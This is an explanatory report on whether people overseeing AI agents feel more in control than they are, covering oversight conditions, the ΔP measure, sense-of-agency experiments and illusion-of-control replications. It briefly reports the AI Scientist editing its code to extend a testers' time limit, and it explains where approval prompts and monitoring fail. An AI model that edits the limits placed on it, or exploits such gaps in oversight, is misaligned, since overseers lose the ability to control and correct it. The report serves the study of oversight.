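# Do people overseeing AI agents feel more in control than they are?

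## What an overseer can control, and what control means here

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a goal from a person and carries out the steps itself. Unlike a chatbot, which replies with text, an agent runs commands, edits files, fills in web forms and sends messages, sometimes for hours at a stretch. An agent's overseer is the person who approves, watches or reviews that work, or who can stop it. Companies that sell agents tend to tell overseers that they are in charge. "Most importantly, you're always in control," OpenAI wrote in *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025). In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 primer from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh quote this line as a concise statement of the common belief that putting a human in the loop is enough to secure oversight.

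Passi and Singh's own fieldwork gives a reason to doubt that working controls are enough. They followed a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, the agent had to use video of fruit flies under a small LED to compare how fast they moved with the light on and off. The accepted method is to compute an average for each fly and then average across the group. The agent returned a tidy file with numbers within the team's tolerance, but when the researchers reviewed how it had worked, they found that it had skipped the per-fly step. It had used data from one heavily labelled fly to stand in for all the others, and by luck that fly moved at close to the group's average speed. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, described the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong". Anyone who had checked only the output would have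 accepted it, even though all the controls still worked.

### Where a person can act on an agent

An AI agent combines a language model, which interprets the goal and breaks it into a plan, with software that carries out the plan through tools, files and online services. The result can differ from what the person asked for, a problem Passi and Singh call the goal-plan-execution gap. They cite the AI Scientist, a research system that Sakana AI introduced in 2024. When its experiments ran past the testers' time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, but it should have made the experiments faster. A person who delegates work to an agent also delegates some of the judgement about how to do it.

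An overseer can first act before the agent starts, by writing the task, choosing which folders, accounts and websites the agent can reach, capping its spending or running time, and deciding which steps need permission. Setting these limits is powerful, since the agent can't delete files it can't open, but it requires foresight. The biology team argued over how detailed the instructions should be, because a sparse prompt left the agent to invent the method, while a very detailed one came close to doing the scientific work for it.

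An overseer can also approve a whole plan or one action at a time. An agent's request for permission to take a particular action is called an approval prompt. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) point out that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in the details of a later command, while a person who sees every command may miss the one that matters among hundreds.

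While the agent runs, the overseer can watch its trace, the record of plans, steps and screenshots that it shows them. In the primer, Ryo gives an example of an error that is hard to spot this way. Some of the laboratory's analyses pass data between two programming languages, one of which counts from zero and the other from one. If the agent overlooks this, every label in the analysis shifts by one video frame. The code runs without errors and the plot looks plausible, but each label describes the wrong moment in the fly's movement.

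The overseer can also stop the agent, take over from it or withdraw its access. All of this depends on timing. If the agent does something irreversible before asking the overseer, the exchange is, in Zhu and Cai's phrase, "notification rather than control".

The overseer can still review the finished result and, with enough patience, the log of the steps behind it. Passi and Singh describe a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, on a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer it, and anyone auditing the answer would have had to read a log of 7,230 words.

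In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) trace these positions to the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account of people who supervise automated machinery. Sheridan's supervisor plans the task, teaches it to the machine, monitors, intervenes, and learns from the outcome. Monitoring is the hardest of these to keep up, since attention drifts, and more automation leaves less that a person can feasibly monitor. Baum and colleagues conclude that oversight of agents has to rely mainly on what people do before and after the run.

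Vendors use the word "control" to mean different things. For ChatGPT agent in 2025, OpenAI meant that the agent asked permission before consequential actions such as purchases, that certain tasks such as sending email required supervision, and that users could interrupt the agent, take over the browser or stop the task. ChatGPT Work has since replaced that product, according to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent*. The launch announcement, OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), says users "remain in control" because they decide what the agent can access, when it should check in and when it needs approval. It also says the agent can stay with a project for hours and keep working while the user is away from both computer and phone, so users exercise much of this control in advance. The French company Mistral offers less control in one respect, because its agent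 starts at once, with no plan to approve. Mistral's *Safety and approvals* tells users that they stay in control by, among other things, following a live to-do list. Following a list is only observation unless the person can recognise a bad step and halt it in time.

### What makes an intervention count

Passi and Singh set four conditions for effective oversight of an agent:

- Knowledge: the overseer understands what the system can and cannot do, how it tends to fail, and what its controls are for.
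- Observation: they can see and interpret the intermediate steps, assumptions and tool use as well as the final output.
- Control: they can direct how the system works, for instance by limiting its tools and data, requiring confirmation or ruling out certain courses of action.
- Intervention: they can pause, redirect, roll back or shut down the agent before errors compound.

Intervention depends on knowledge, observation and control. A pause button is of little use to someone who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it. In the agent systems that Passi and Singh examined, builders put most of their effort into intervention, some into control, and much less into knowledge and observation. This is partly because a confirmation prompt is far easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has been doing. The fruit-fly case came out well because the team had both knowledge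 and observation. They knew the laboratory's norm for averaging, and they had a record of the run that they were willing to read.

"Control" in that list means only the power to direct the system. The rest of this report uses the word more broadly and distinguishes the control people feel they have from what they can do.

### Felt control, real control and calibration

Felt control is how much control a person feels or believes they have, however a researcher measures it. It includes considered opinions and the more immediate experience of causing things to happen, which psychologists call the sense of agency. It differs from satisfaction with the system. In a survey of 153 chatbot users, *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) found an average satisfaction score of 4.22 but an average perceived-control score of 3.33, with a modest correlation between them (0.32). Chatbot users' tasks differ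 from an overseer's, but the result suggests that people who like an AI system don't necessarily feel in control of it.

In this report, real control means how much the overseer's own choices change what happens. Some people use "control" differently. *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (2026) compared two online communities interested in agents and found that one used the word for limits on what agents can do, while the other was more concerned with whether agents should count as legitimate or accountable speakers.

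Psychologists who study judgements of cause and effect have a simple measure of such effects, called ΔP ("delta P"). In the terms used here, it is

ΔP = P(outcome if the person acts) − P(outcome if they do not)

As *Context and Time in Causal Learning* explains, the value ranges from +1, where the outcome always follows the action and never occurs without it, to −1, where the action always prevents an outcome that would otherwise occur. At zero, the action makes no difference to whether the outcome occurs.

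People easily forget the second term. *Investigating the sense of agency and its relation to subclinical traits* recounts a classic experiment by David Shanks and Anthony Dickinson in which an outcome followed a button press with probability 0.85 in every group of participants. The groups differed in how often the outcome occurred without a press. If it never occurs without a press, ΔP is 0.85 and the presser has a great deal of control. If it occurs 85% of the time anyway, ΔP is zero, although the experience of pressing the button and seeing the result is the same.

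Suppose an overseer watches 40 runs in which an agent starts to delete the wrong files. In 20 runs the overseer presses stop, but files are still lost in 12 of them because the agent deletes them before the overseer presses the button. In the other 20 the overseer does nothing, and files are lost in 16; in the remaining four, the agent detects its own mistake. The difference in loss rates, ΔP, is 12/20 − 16/20, or −0.20, so the overseer has a little control over whether files are lost. They may still have perfect control over whether the agent keeps running, since the stop button halts it every time.

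This calculation works only if the two sets of runs are alike apart from the button press. In an ordinary activity log they would differ, because people press stop when a run already looks bad. The raw figures could easily show more lost files after a press than without one, which would make a helpful button look harmful. This is one reason so much of the evidence comes from laboratories. *Using Mobile Phones to Examine and Enhance Perceptions of Control* notes that to show someone feels control they do not have, the experimenter has to know and be able to adjust how much control the person really has, which is almost never possible outside the laboratory.

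Calibration is the degree to which felt control matches real control across situations. Someone who feels moderately in control of everything may be right on average, but they can't use that feeling to judge where their control is strong or weak. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports this pattern among 36 people overseeing agents that wrote code. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, while their success at finding defects varied substantially.

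Calibration of control also differs from calibration of trust, the more familiar topic in automation research. *Self++* (2026) draws a related distinction between trust in the system and confidence in oneself, and argues that users have to calibrate both. An overseer can be right that an agent rarely makes mistakes but wrong about their own chances of catching one.

### Controlling the action and controlling the harm

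When someone answers an approval prompt, the action runs if they click "approve" and does not run if they click "reject". For the outcome "this action runs", ΔP is therefore 1 − 0 = 1, the maximum possible control. It would be surprising if the person did not feel in control of that outcome.

Control can also be measured with harm as the outcome. If an agent makes 100 requests, 10 of which would do damage, and nobody checks them, all 100 go ahead and the chance of harm per request is 0.10. An overseer who rejects 10 requests but cannot tell the harmful ones from the rest stops one harmful action on average and lets nine through. This lowers the chance of harm to 0.09, a difference of −0.01. Suppose another overseer also rejects 10 requests but can read the commands, and nine of the 10 are harmful. The chance of harm then falls to 0.01, a difference of −0.09. The second overseer has nine times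 as much control over harm, even though both had the same button, used it equally often and had complete control over each action.

The overseer who cannot read the commands could prevent all the harm by rejecting everything, and sometimes that is the right thing to do. But it also blocks the 90 useful actions, which amounts to not using the agent. Worthwhile control over harm requires telling harmful requests from harmless ones, so a catch rate (the share of bad actions that an overseer stops) means little without the share of harmless actions that the same person blocks.

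Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction more generally in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They argue that an effective overseer needs causal power (an action that changes the outcome) and epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation to see which action to take and when), along with self-control and fitting intentions. A stop button that does not work gives the overseer only what they call a pseudo-option. The buttons on approval prompts usually do work, so if an overseer still lacks control over harm, the more likely reason is a lack of knowledge. People's feelings seem to follow both causal power and epistemic access to some extent. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on human oversight that involved a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and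 the crash than participants who had one.

Knowledge of each action may not be enough either. Baum and colleagues imagine a research-group leader whose agent handles her correspondence, dozens of items an hour. The agent has a sensible reason for declining each meeting, such as a taken slot or a peripheral topic. Over a week, though, most of the refusals go to students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. If she had approved every refusal one by one, she would have judged each correctly and still produced a result she would disown, because the harm lies in the pattern of refusals, which no single prompt shows.

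### Errors in both directions

Overseers can feel more in control than they are, or less. Most criticism of human oversight concerns the first case, and laboratory work makes it plausible. *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur* found that people frequently reported control over events they had not influenced, typically when their actions happened to coincide with the events. An overseer who makes this mistake relies on a check that does little. They may grant the agent wider permissions than they otherwise would, and their employer may count the human reviewer as a safeguard and skip others. Paperwork can encourage the same mistake. Baum and colleagues concede that their own scheme of written rules and regular inspections could end up producing records that give an appearance of control whether or not anyone exercises it. When something then goes wrong, the overseer is the obvious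 person to blame. Passi and Singh borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for people in this position, who absorb responsibility for failures that others helped cause.

Underestimating one's control also causes problems. Suppose an agent works only on a copy of the files, so the owner can undo anything it does. An owner who doesn't realize this may interrupt constantly, take over tasks that were going well, and lose the benefit of delegating. Sterz and colleagues note that people override accurate outputs when they trust the system too little or think too highly of their own abilities, so needless interference does not by itself show whether an overseer feels too much or too little control. Others may give up. If overseers believe that their answers to the agent's prompts change nothing, they have no reason to read the prompts, and may fail to stop a harmful action that they could have stopped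 by paying attention.

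## How the feeling of control arises and how it is measured

Most of what psychologists know about the sense of agency comes from laboratory studies of very simple events, typically a keypress followed a fraction of a second later by a tone. Overseeing an AI agent is very different, but the studies are still useful because they identify the cues that lead people to conclude "I did that". An overseer has only some of those cues.

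### Predicting the effects of one's own movements

When a person decides to move an arm, the brain sends a command to the muscles. In the comparator model, it also sends a copy of the command (the efference copy) to an internal model of the body, which predicts what the movement will look and feel like. The brain then compares this prediction with the sensory input. If the two match, the person experiences the movement as their own. If they don't, something else seems to have caused it. According to the entry on the sense of agency in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Hermann von Helmholtz proposed an early version of this idea to explain why the world appears to stay still when the eyes move. He suggested that the brain uses the command to the eyes to predict how the image will shift, and then subtracts that shift.

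A comparison like this should work less well when the effect comes late, and it seems to. In *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* (Wen, Yamashita and Asama, 2015), 17 people steered a dot across a screen with two keys and rated how much control they had over it. Their ratings fell as the dot's response time rose from 100 to 700 milliseconds.

In the model, a perfect match leaves an error of zero, and the encyclopedia entry questions how the absence of a signal could produce a positive experience of having done something. A different problem matters more for oversight. *Sense of Agency for Movements* (Christensen and Grünbaum, 2018) points out that the model grew out of studies of sensations closely tied to the movement itself, whereas standard agency experiments concern events in the outside world, such as a tone.

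An overseer cares almost entirely about events in the world. When they click "approve", the comparator can confirm that the finger goes down, the button changes colour and the prompt disappears as expected. But approving a spelling correction takes the same finger movement as approving the deletion of a database, so the motor command can't be used to predict what the agent will do next.

### Working out authorship afterwards

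According to the psychologist Daniel Wegner, the feeling of having caused an event comes mainly from inference. People feel that they caused an event when they had a thought about it just beforehand (priority), the thought matched the event (consistency), and no other cause was obvious (exclusivity). The feeling can be wrong because these conditions can be met even when the thought didn't produce the event.

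*Vicarious Agency* (Wegner, Sparrow and Winerman, 2004) measured how much control people felt over arms they did not control at all. In this "helping hands" setup, each participant wore a smock and faced a mirror, with their own arms hidden at their sides. A helper stood behind them, out of sight, and reached forward through the sleeves, so that the helper's gloved hands appeared where the participant's should have been. The helper followed 26 instructions heard over headphones, such as to wave hello with the right hand. Sixteen participants heard the same instructions and 17 heard nothing. Afterwards, they rated from 1 to 7 how much control they had felt over the arms and how far they had felt they were willing them to move. The two ratings together averaged 3.00 for people who had heard the instructions and 2.05 for people who had not.

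A second experiment, with 137 students, added a group who heard the wrong instructions. They felt about as little control (an average rating of 1.77) as people who heard nothing (1.74), while people who heard matching instructions averaged 2.46. The third experiment varied when participants heard the instructions. Their average rating was 2.55 when they heard them three seconds before the helper did, 1.71 when they heard them three seconds after, and 1.82 when they heard nothing.

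None of these averages reached the midpoint of the scale, so people mostly reported that they did not control the arms. In the third experiment, the group that repeated the original condition averaged only 2.02, and the significant difference came from pooling it with three other groups that had also heard the instructions in time.

Participants might also have been saying what they thought the experimenters wanted to hear. Against this, Wegner and colleagues report that people who had heard matching instructions kept sweating in response to a rubber band snapped on the helper's wrist, while the other participants' response faded. However, how much a person sweated in response to the snap was almost unrelated to how much control they reported.

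An overseer only partly meets Wegner's three conditions. An approval prompt previews the action that follows, which should raise the overseer's feeling of control even if they have no idea whether the action is a good one. Reading the log of a finished run is more like hearing the instruction late, because the overseer learns of each action after it has happened. Exclusivity is weak in both cases, since the agent is an obvious alternative cause.

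The feeling of control may also depend on timing. Wegner and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people felt more authorship of an action when a related thought came one or five seconds before it than when the thought came 30 seconds before. If approvals work the same way, approving a plan half an hour before the agent reaches the relevant step would add less to the overseer's feeling of control than approving the step itself. This is a guess based on experiments with much simpler actions, and a plan that someone has read and remembered may stay in mind longer than a word heard over headphones.

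### A feeling and a judgement

Synofzik, Vosgerau and Voss (2013), in *The experience of agency*, argue that prediction and inference explain different parts of the sense of agency. The feeling of agency is automatically registering that one is, or is not, the source of an event, while the judgement of agency is a belief about who caused it. The comparator may explain much of the feeling, but it can't explain how someone reaches a considered judgement about responsibility. Inference, as Wegner describes it, fits the judgement but doesn't readily explain the feeling. Inference would come too late to keep the visual world steady during an eye movement, and even crickets can distinguish sensations they produce from those with an outside source, presumably without drawing conclusions about authorship.

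The comparator model, in turn, does not easily explain the helping-hands result. Participants kept their own arms still, so they probably had no motor command from which to predict the movements they saw, yet the previews increased their sense of control.

Synofzik and colleagues propose that the brain combines many cues, weighting each one by how reliable it is at the time. Predictions from motor commands usually get the most weight because they are fast and precise. When they are missing or vague, the brain relies more on what the person perceives afterwards, including whether the outcome was good or bad. The judgement of control builds on the feeling of control but also uses background beliefs, social norms and knowledge of the situation, such as knowing that nobody else was in the room, so it can differ from the feeling.

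On this account, overseers have no motor cue for anything the agent does after they click to approve an action, so their sense of control has to rest on other evidence. They remember approving the action, and they can see that the task succeeded. Wen and colleagues also argue that people rely on how well a task is going when they can't easily match their actions to the feedback. Overseers may also know that their employer lists them as the reviewer, and the vendor may have told them that they are always in control. An overseer could have all this evidence and still be unable to tell a harmful request from a harmless one. A long run of good results could therefore make overseers feel more in control even if their approvals had made no difference to any of those results.

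### Asking people how much control they had

The simplest way to measure felt control is to ask people about it, but researchers word the question differently, and the wording matters. Wegner and colleagues asked about control and about conscious willing. Wen and colleagues asked people to rate how much control they had over the dot on a nine-point scale. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) asked people how much they felt they had caused a game character to move, from 0 ("I did not cause the movement") to 4 ("It was me who caused the movement"). *Working with an Online Artificial Partner* (Le, Burke and Bayliss, 2026) used a slider from 1 ("No Control") to 100 ("Full Control").

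Causing something is different from controlling it. A person who trips over a power cable causes the computer to shut down but has little control over what happens. People can also answer similar-sounding questions differently. In the first two helping-hands experiments, ratings of control and willing correlated at only 0.44 and 0.38.

Ratings of control also lack a natural zero. Le and colleagues included a condition in which participants just watched a growing circle stop on its own. They had no control over it, but in the first experiment their average rating was 32 out of 100. When people stopped the circle themselves, working alone, the average was 69. The 69 is informative only when compared with the 32, because people seem to rate their control at about a third of the scale even when they have none.

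Asking people about their agency causes other problems. The encyclopedia entry notes that "Did you do that?" is a bizarre question when someone has just pressed a key and nobody else could have. *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* adds that participants may give the answers they think the researcher expects, and that reflecting on their agency might change the experience the researcher wanted to measure.

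### Timing what people perceive

To get around these problems, many researchers infer the feeling of agency from a quirk of time perception. People who press a key that causes a tone tend to perceive the keypress and the tone as closer together than they were. Psychologists call this temporal binding, or intentional binding if they think it depends on intention.

The original method uses a Libet clock, a dial whose hand goes round once every 2,560 ms in the version that *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* describes. The participant watches the hand and presses a key whenever they like, and a tone follows 250 ms later. In one block of trials they report where the hand was when they pressed the key, and in another where it was when they heard the tone. They also do two control blocks, one with only the keypress and one with only the tone.

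Suppose someone judges that a keypress happened 15 ms later when it causes a tone than when it doesn't, and that the tone happened 45 ms earlier when they caused it than when they didn't. *Beyond the "urge to move"* calls these shifts action binding and tone binding. Researchers sometimes add the two together, which gives 60 ms in this example.

Measurements with the clock have shown that prediction and inference both play a part. The encyclopedia entry describes an experiment in which James Moore and Patrick Haggard varied how often a tone followed the keypress. When a tone was likely, people perceived their keypress as later than it was even on trials without a tone, so the expectation alone must have been enough to cause the shift. When a tone was less likely, the shift appeared only on trials where the tone sounded, which means that an event after the keypress changed when people thought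 they had pressed the key.

The clock takes a lot of time and doesn't suit tasks that already keep the eyes busy. Interval estimation is quicker. In the first experiment by Didion and colleagues, participants heard or saw two events between 200 and 700 ms apart, then picked a duration from a list of 50 to 1,000 ms in steps of 50. The list extended beyond the real range so that people could err in both directions. They first practised for 40 rounds and saw the correct answer after each one.

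The score is the judged interval minus the real one. If the real interval was 400 ms and the person judged it to be 350 ms, then

error = 350 − 400 = −50 ms

A negative error means that the interval seemed shorter than it was. But people misjudge short intervals for many reasons, so the −50 ms error alone doesn't show binding. Suppose the same person watches the same two events, 400 ms apart, without acting, and judges the interval to be 390 ms. That error is −10 ms, so the part associated with acting is −50 − (−10), or −40 ms. If they had judged the interval to be 340 ms while only watching, acting would have made it seem longer, even though the original error was negative.

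In interval reproduction, participants reproduce the length of a gap with an action instead of estimating it as a number. In the experiments by Le and colleagues, a tone sounded when the circle stopped, and the circle changed colour a moment later. Participants then held down the space bar for as long as they thought the gap had lasted. The score is the reproduced time divided by the real time, so reproducing 400 ms as 350 ms would give 0.875. In the first experiment, people who stopped the circle themselves, working alone, averaged 0.98, which looks almost perfectly accurate. The binding shows up only when this score is compared with the average of 1.10 in the watching condition.

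### What the control condition must match

A good control condition differs from the main condition only in that the participant doesn't act. The events, delays, sights, sounds and touch should be the same, the starting point should be equally clear, and the first event should seem just as much the cause of the second. If the conditions differ in any other way, the result may have nothing to do with agency.

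In *Method matters*, Silver, Tatler and colleagues (2026) describe a problem with their own control condition. They tested intervals from 200 to 2,600 ms online, with some participants pressing a key and others, as the control, watching a button on the screen go down. Intervals tended to seem shorter to the people who only watched, which is the opposite of the usual finding. Silver and colleagues think this is because the on-screen button moved instantly, so its start was clear, whereas people who pressed a key may have started timing from their decision to press or from the first movement of the finger.

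The experiment also showed that estimation and reproduction are not interchangeable. The difference between acting and watching depended on which method people used, and the two methods often gave opposite patterns as the intervals grew longer. Reproduction works poorly for very short intervals because starting and stopping a movement takes time, and participants greatly overshot at 200 ms. Silver and colleagues collected the data online and excluded about a third of the participants, so a laboratory might get cleaner results. Still, a small binding effect measured online with only one method is weak evidence about anyone's sense of agency.

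### Does binding measure agency at all?

The case for using binding to measure agency began with early experiments that found it when people pressed a key voluntarily, but not when the movement was passive or triggered by magnetic stimulation of the brain. Critics reply that these conditions differed in more than intention, because people who press a key voluntarily can also better predict when the movement will happen and have a clearer impression that it caused the event that followed.

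Suzuki and colleagues (2019), in *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action*, used virtual reality to try to remove the other differences. Participants either pressed a virtual button, watched a replay of a virtual hand pressing it, or saw the button go down by itself. They judged the interval before the tone to be just as short when they watched the hand as when they pressed the button, although they reported more agency when they pressed it. NeuroBanter's blog post about the study, *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019), explains the alternative, causal binding, in which events seem closer together in time whenever the brain infers that they share a cause, and an intention is just one reason to infer that.

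Other work also questions whether binding depends on intention. Marc Buehner found binding when a machine, with no intention behind it, caused the second event. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* argues that where intention has made a difference, the difference was rather small. *No evidence in favor of the existence of "intentional" binding* (2024) goes further and attributes the earlier findings to confounded conditions. Gutzeit, Weller and colleagues raise a similar doubt in *Intentional Binding Merely A Procedural Confound* (2023).

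The best reply comes from Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, who ran the virtual-reality experiment three more times, with 26 people each time, and did not get Suzuki's result. The real intervals averaged 467 ms. These were the average judgements:

| Experiment | Pressed the button | Watched a virtual hand press it | Saw the button move by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 271 ms | 335 ms | 308 ms |
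| 2 | 315 ms | 351 ms | 346 ms |
| 3 | 378 ms | 410 ms | 411 ms |

Participants underestimated the intervals in every condition, including when they did nothing and saw no hand, so underestimation alone can't be a sign of agency. But they underestimated by 32 to 64 ms more when they pressed the button than when they watched the hand. Wiesing and Zimmermann conclude that intention drives binding. They could not establish why their results differed from Suzuki's. They first proposed that people's guesses in the original study had drifted towards the average interval, but that explanation did not hold up. They now suspect the device that tracked participants' hands.

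Their conclusion seems a little too strong, because people who pressed the button were moving as well as intending to move, and the experiment can't separate the two. The data fit a more modest position, which Le and colleagues also defend. Perceived causation can produce binding on its own, and comparing an action with a well-matched control condition can isolate the additional binding that comes from acting. In a meta-analysis that the encyclopedia entry cites, people showed binding for actions they watched someone else perform, but less than for their own, which also fits this position. So a raw error of −50 ms isn't evidence about the feeling of agency, but a difference between matched conditions can be, though the critics dispute even that.

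### Why ratings and binding disagree

People who report more control often don't show more binding, which suggests that ratings and binding measure different things. *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting* (2026) compared the two in virtual reality, for active and passive movements at delays of 200, 400 and 600 ms. Of the six correlations, only the one for active movements at 200 ms was significant, at a moderate 0.48 in the expected direction. For active movements at 600 ms, the correlation was close to zero. *Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism* (2026) also reports that longer delays make the measures agree less.

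One explanation, based on a distinction that Synofzik and colleagues draw, is that binding reflects the quick link between an action and its effect, while a rating also reflects what the person knows and believes about the situation. New information could then change the rating without changing the binding, or move the two in opposite directions, as happened when Le and colleagues told participants that an artificial partner could also act.

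The weak correlation may also be partly due to noise. Two noisy measures will correlate weakly even if they tap the same experience, and the timing methods are noisy enough to disagree among themselves. If the critics are right that binding tracks perceived causation, there is also little reason to expect it to follow felt control closely. *Comparing Metacognitive Representations of Bodily and External Agency* (2026) argues more generally that timing measures are only a proxy for what a person experiences. That favours asking overseers how in control they feel, despite the faults of rating scales.

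### When the effect comes minutes after the approval

If an overseer approves a batch of customer emails at 10:00 and the agent sends them at 10:06, binding is almost no use for measuring the overseer's sense of control over those emails. Limerick, Coyle and Moore (2014), in *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, recommend the method for interactions that take less than a second and warn that it may not suit much longer ones, although they mention research suggesting that binding occurs over longer periods. A person who has to judge a gap of six minutes (360,000 ms) will look at a clock or think about what they did in the meantime, and either would obscure an effect of 40 ms.

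A researcher could instead measure the interval between the click and the message "Approved" on the screen. That would be a reasonable test of whether the button feels responsive, but it wouldn't measure felt control over the agent, since a fast, satisfying button works equally well for someone who hasn't read the prompt.

People can rate their control over an outcome however long after the action it occurs, as long as the question names the outcome. An overseer may feel fully in control of whether the emails go out, somewhat in control of what they say, and hardly in control of whether one reaches the wrong customer. If the question is only "How much control did you have?", the overseer has to decide what to rate, and the click is the easiest thing to think of. The encyclopedia entry makes a similar distinction. When someone books a trip by clicking a button on a travel website, it places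 control over the click and control over the trip at different levels of the same action. It adds that few experiments have looked at how the levels combine.

When the overseer is asked also matters. At 10:01 they can judge their control only from the approval and their general beliefs about the agent. By 10:10 they may know that every email arrived safely, or that one went badly wrong, and this can change how much control they think they had. Asking at both times would separate the effect of approving from the effect of the result. Because people report some control even over events they only watched, the study would also need a group of overseers whose answers to the prompts change nothing, to measure how much control people report when they have none.

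## When people overestimate and underestimate their control

The best-known evidence that people misjudge their control comes from a lottery. In 1975 the psychologist Ellen Langer let some people choose their own ticket and gave others a ticket at random. Every ticket had the same chance of winning. When an experimenter offered to buy the tickets back, people who had chosen theirs wanted an average of $8.67 and the others wanted $1.96, according to Monson, James and colleagues (2024), in *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition*. Choosers were also twice as likely to refuse to sell. Langer called this an illusion of control. She thought people treat a game of chance as a game of skill when it includes choice, competition, familiar materials or active involvement, and so expect to win more often than the odds justify.

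The evidence that choosing is enough to create this expectation is now weak. If it were enough, every approval prompt would inflate the overseer's sense of control, even if they couldn't understand the request.

### Choosing among identical options

People may ask a high price for a ticket without expecting it to win. Langer's tickets carried football players, letters or symbols, so people who chose their own may have picked a favourite and liked it more. They may also have worried that they would regret selling a ticket they had picked if it won. Klusowski et al. (2021) raise both objections in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*. They tested the expectation of success more directly in 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, and registered their analysis plans in advance. They had assumed that Langer's effect would be robust.

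In Klusowski et al.'s first experiment, 794 people played a lottery with three numbers between one and six. Some picked their own numbers, and the computer picked for the rest. On a scale from 1 to 9, choosers rated their chance of winning at 5.49 on average and the others at 5.45. It didn't matter whether they chose before or after the computer drew the winning number. In another experiment, people could bet some of a 50-cent bonus on their number, and both groups bet an average of 21 cents. In a test with real chocolates that looked the same, people who chose one neither expected to enjoy it more nor enjoyed it more than people who were given one.

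To check whether the questions could detect a difference, Klusowski et al. gave some people a choice that mattered. When all six lottery numbers had a 35% chance of winning, choosers and non-choosers both bet 18 cents. When the chances ranged from 10% to 60%, so that people could pick a better number, choosers bet 25 cents and non-choosers bet 20.

Four later experiments found a difference that looked like the illusion but, as Klusowski et al. point out, can arise even if choosing changes nobody's mind. People chose or were given one of several identical boxes, one of which held a dollar, and estimated the probability that theirs held it. In the first version with three boxes, the average estimate was 35.6% among choosers and 32.1% among non-choosers.

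Suppose one person in five has a hunch from the start that the middle box has a 50% chance and the other two have 25% each. Everyone else thinks the boxes are equal. If people choose, those with the hunch take the middle box, so the average estimate is

0.8 × 33.3% + 0.2 × 50% = 36.7%

If the computer assigns the boxes at random, people with the hunch get the middle one only a third of the time, and their estimates average 33.3%, the same as everyone else's. People who choose their own box look over three percentage points more optimistic, but only because they can act on a belief they already held.

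To find out which explanation was right, Klusowski et al. asked some people for their estimates before anyone had a box, some after they chose one and some after they received one. They compared the highest probability each person gave to any box, which should be higher after a choice if choosing causes an illusion. In the last experiment it averaged 38.0% beforehand, 37.3% after choosing and 40.6% after receiving a box, so choosing did not raise it.

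Monson and colleagues repeated this experiment with 3,064 people. They found that 22.0% of choosers gave the boxes unequal chances, as did 22.2% of people who received a box and 20.7% of people who answered beforehand. The comparison between choosers and recipients favoured "no difference" over "some difference" by about 50 to 1. Superstition was a much better predictor than choosing. People who believed in fate, horoscopes or lucky numbers were more likely to rate the boxes unequally. They also gave their own box a higher chance, and this link was strongest among choosers, as we would expect if superstitious people pick the box they already consider lucky.

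Other researchers had struggled to reproduce Langer's result long before this. Kühberger and three colleagues failed to do so in all four of their experiments in 1995. Filippin and Crosetto (2016) paid participants according to their results and let them control either which lottery they played or how the uncertainty was resolved. Neither kind of control changed their choices or their beliefs about winning.

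*Let me take the wheel* looks more favourable to Langer. Its 78 participants guessed cards, and they were more confident when they used a form of control that couldn't help them. But they were also more likely to use it when they already felt confident, so this could be another case of choices reflecting beliefs. People who paid for this useless control more often also tended to give higher control ratings on a separate task, but their willingness to pay had no significant link with temporal binding. This fits the earlier evidence that ratings and binding measure different things.

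These results don't rule out an effect of choice. Most of the experiments by Klusowski et al. were short online games for a dollar or less, while an overseer may make hundreds of decisions over several weeks. Langer's other proposed causes, such as competition and active involvement, may still matter. The experiments also mostly measured how likely people thought they were to succeed, and a person can feel that a decision was fully theirs without expecting it to go well.

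Suppose an overseer can't tell a harmful command from a harmless one, but their agent does the right thing 95 times out of 100. If the lottery results carry over to overseers, letting this person choose among three plans they can't tell apart shouldn't by itself make them expect a better outcome. Overseers who already believe they can pick good plans would report higher expectations after choosing, though. A company that compared their ratings with those of people who had no choice could easily mistake this existing belief for an effect of the new interface. Asking for a rating before anyone chooses would help separate the two.

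### Early success and frequent success

Another of Langer's findings has held up better. In 1975 Langer and Roth had people guess the results of 30 coin tosses, rigged so that everyone guessed right exactly 15 times. One group got most of its correct guesses early, another got most of them late, and a third had them spread throughout. People who did well early thought they were better at predicting coin tosses than people in the other groups did.

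Eben, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Outcome sequences and illusion of control*, repeated this online with 289 people and the original sequences of wins and losses. In the early-success group, seven of the first ten guesses were right, compared with three of the first ten in the late-success group. These were the differences between the two groups afterwards:

| Question | How much higher the early-success group answered |
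|---|---|
| How good are you at predicting outcomes like these? (0 to 100) | 6.0 points |
| How well would you do if you were distracted? (0 to 100) | 8.1 points |
| How much would you improve with practice? (0 to 100) | No real difference |
| How many of the 30 did you get right? | 1.5 guesses |
| How many of the next 100 would you get right? | 5.7 guesses |

Only the answer about past guesses met the strict significance threshold that Eben and colleagues had set for five comparisons. The groups differed by about 0.4 standard deviations on the sum of all five answers. An earlier meta-analysis of only four studies had put the effect of outcome sequences at 0.89. FORRT's *Heads I win, tails it's chance*, an entry in a database of replications, lists the replication by Eben and colleagues as successful. It lists a companion study as mixed, although that study reproduced the higher estimates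 after early success.

Part of the effect may come from memory. If people who did well early remember more correct guesses than they made, it isn't surprising that they also rate their ability more highly. They would do so even without a wish to feel in control.

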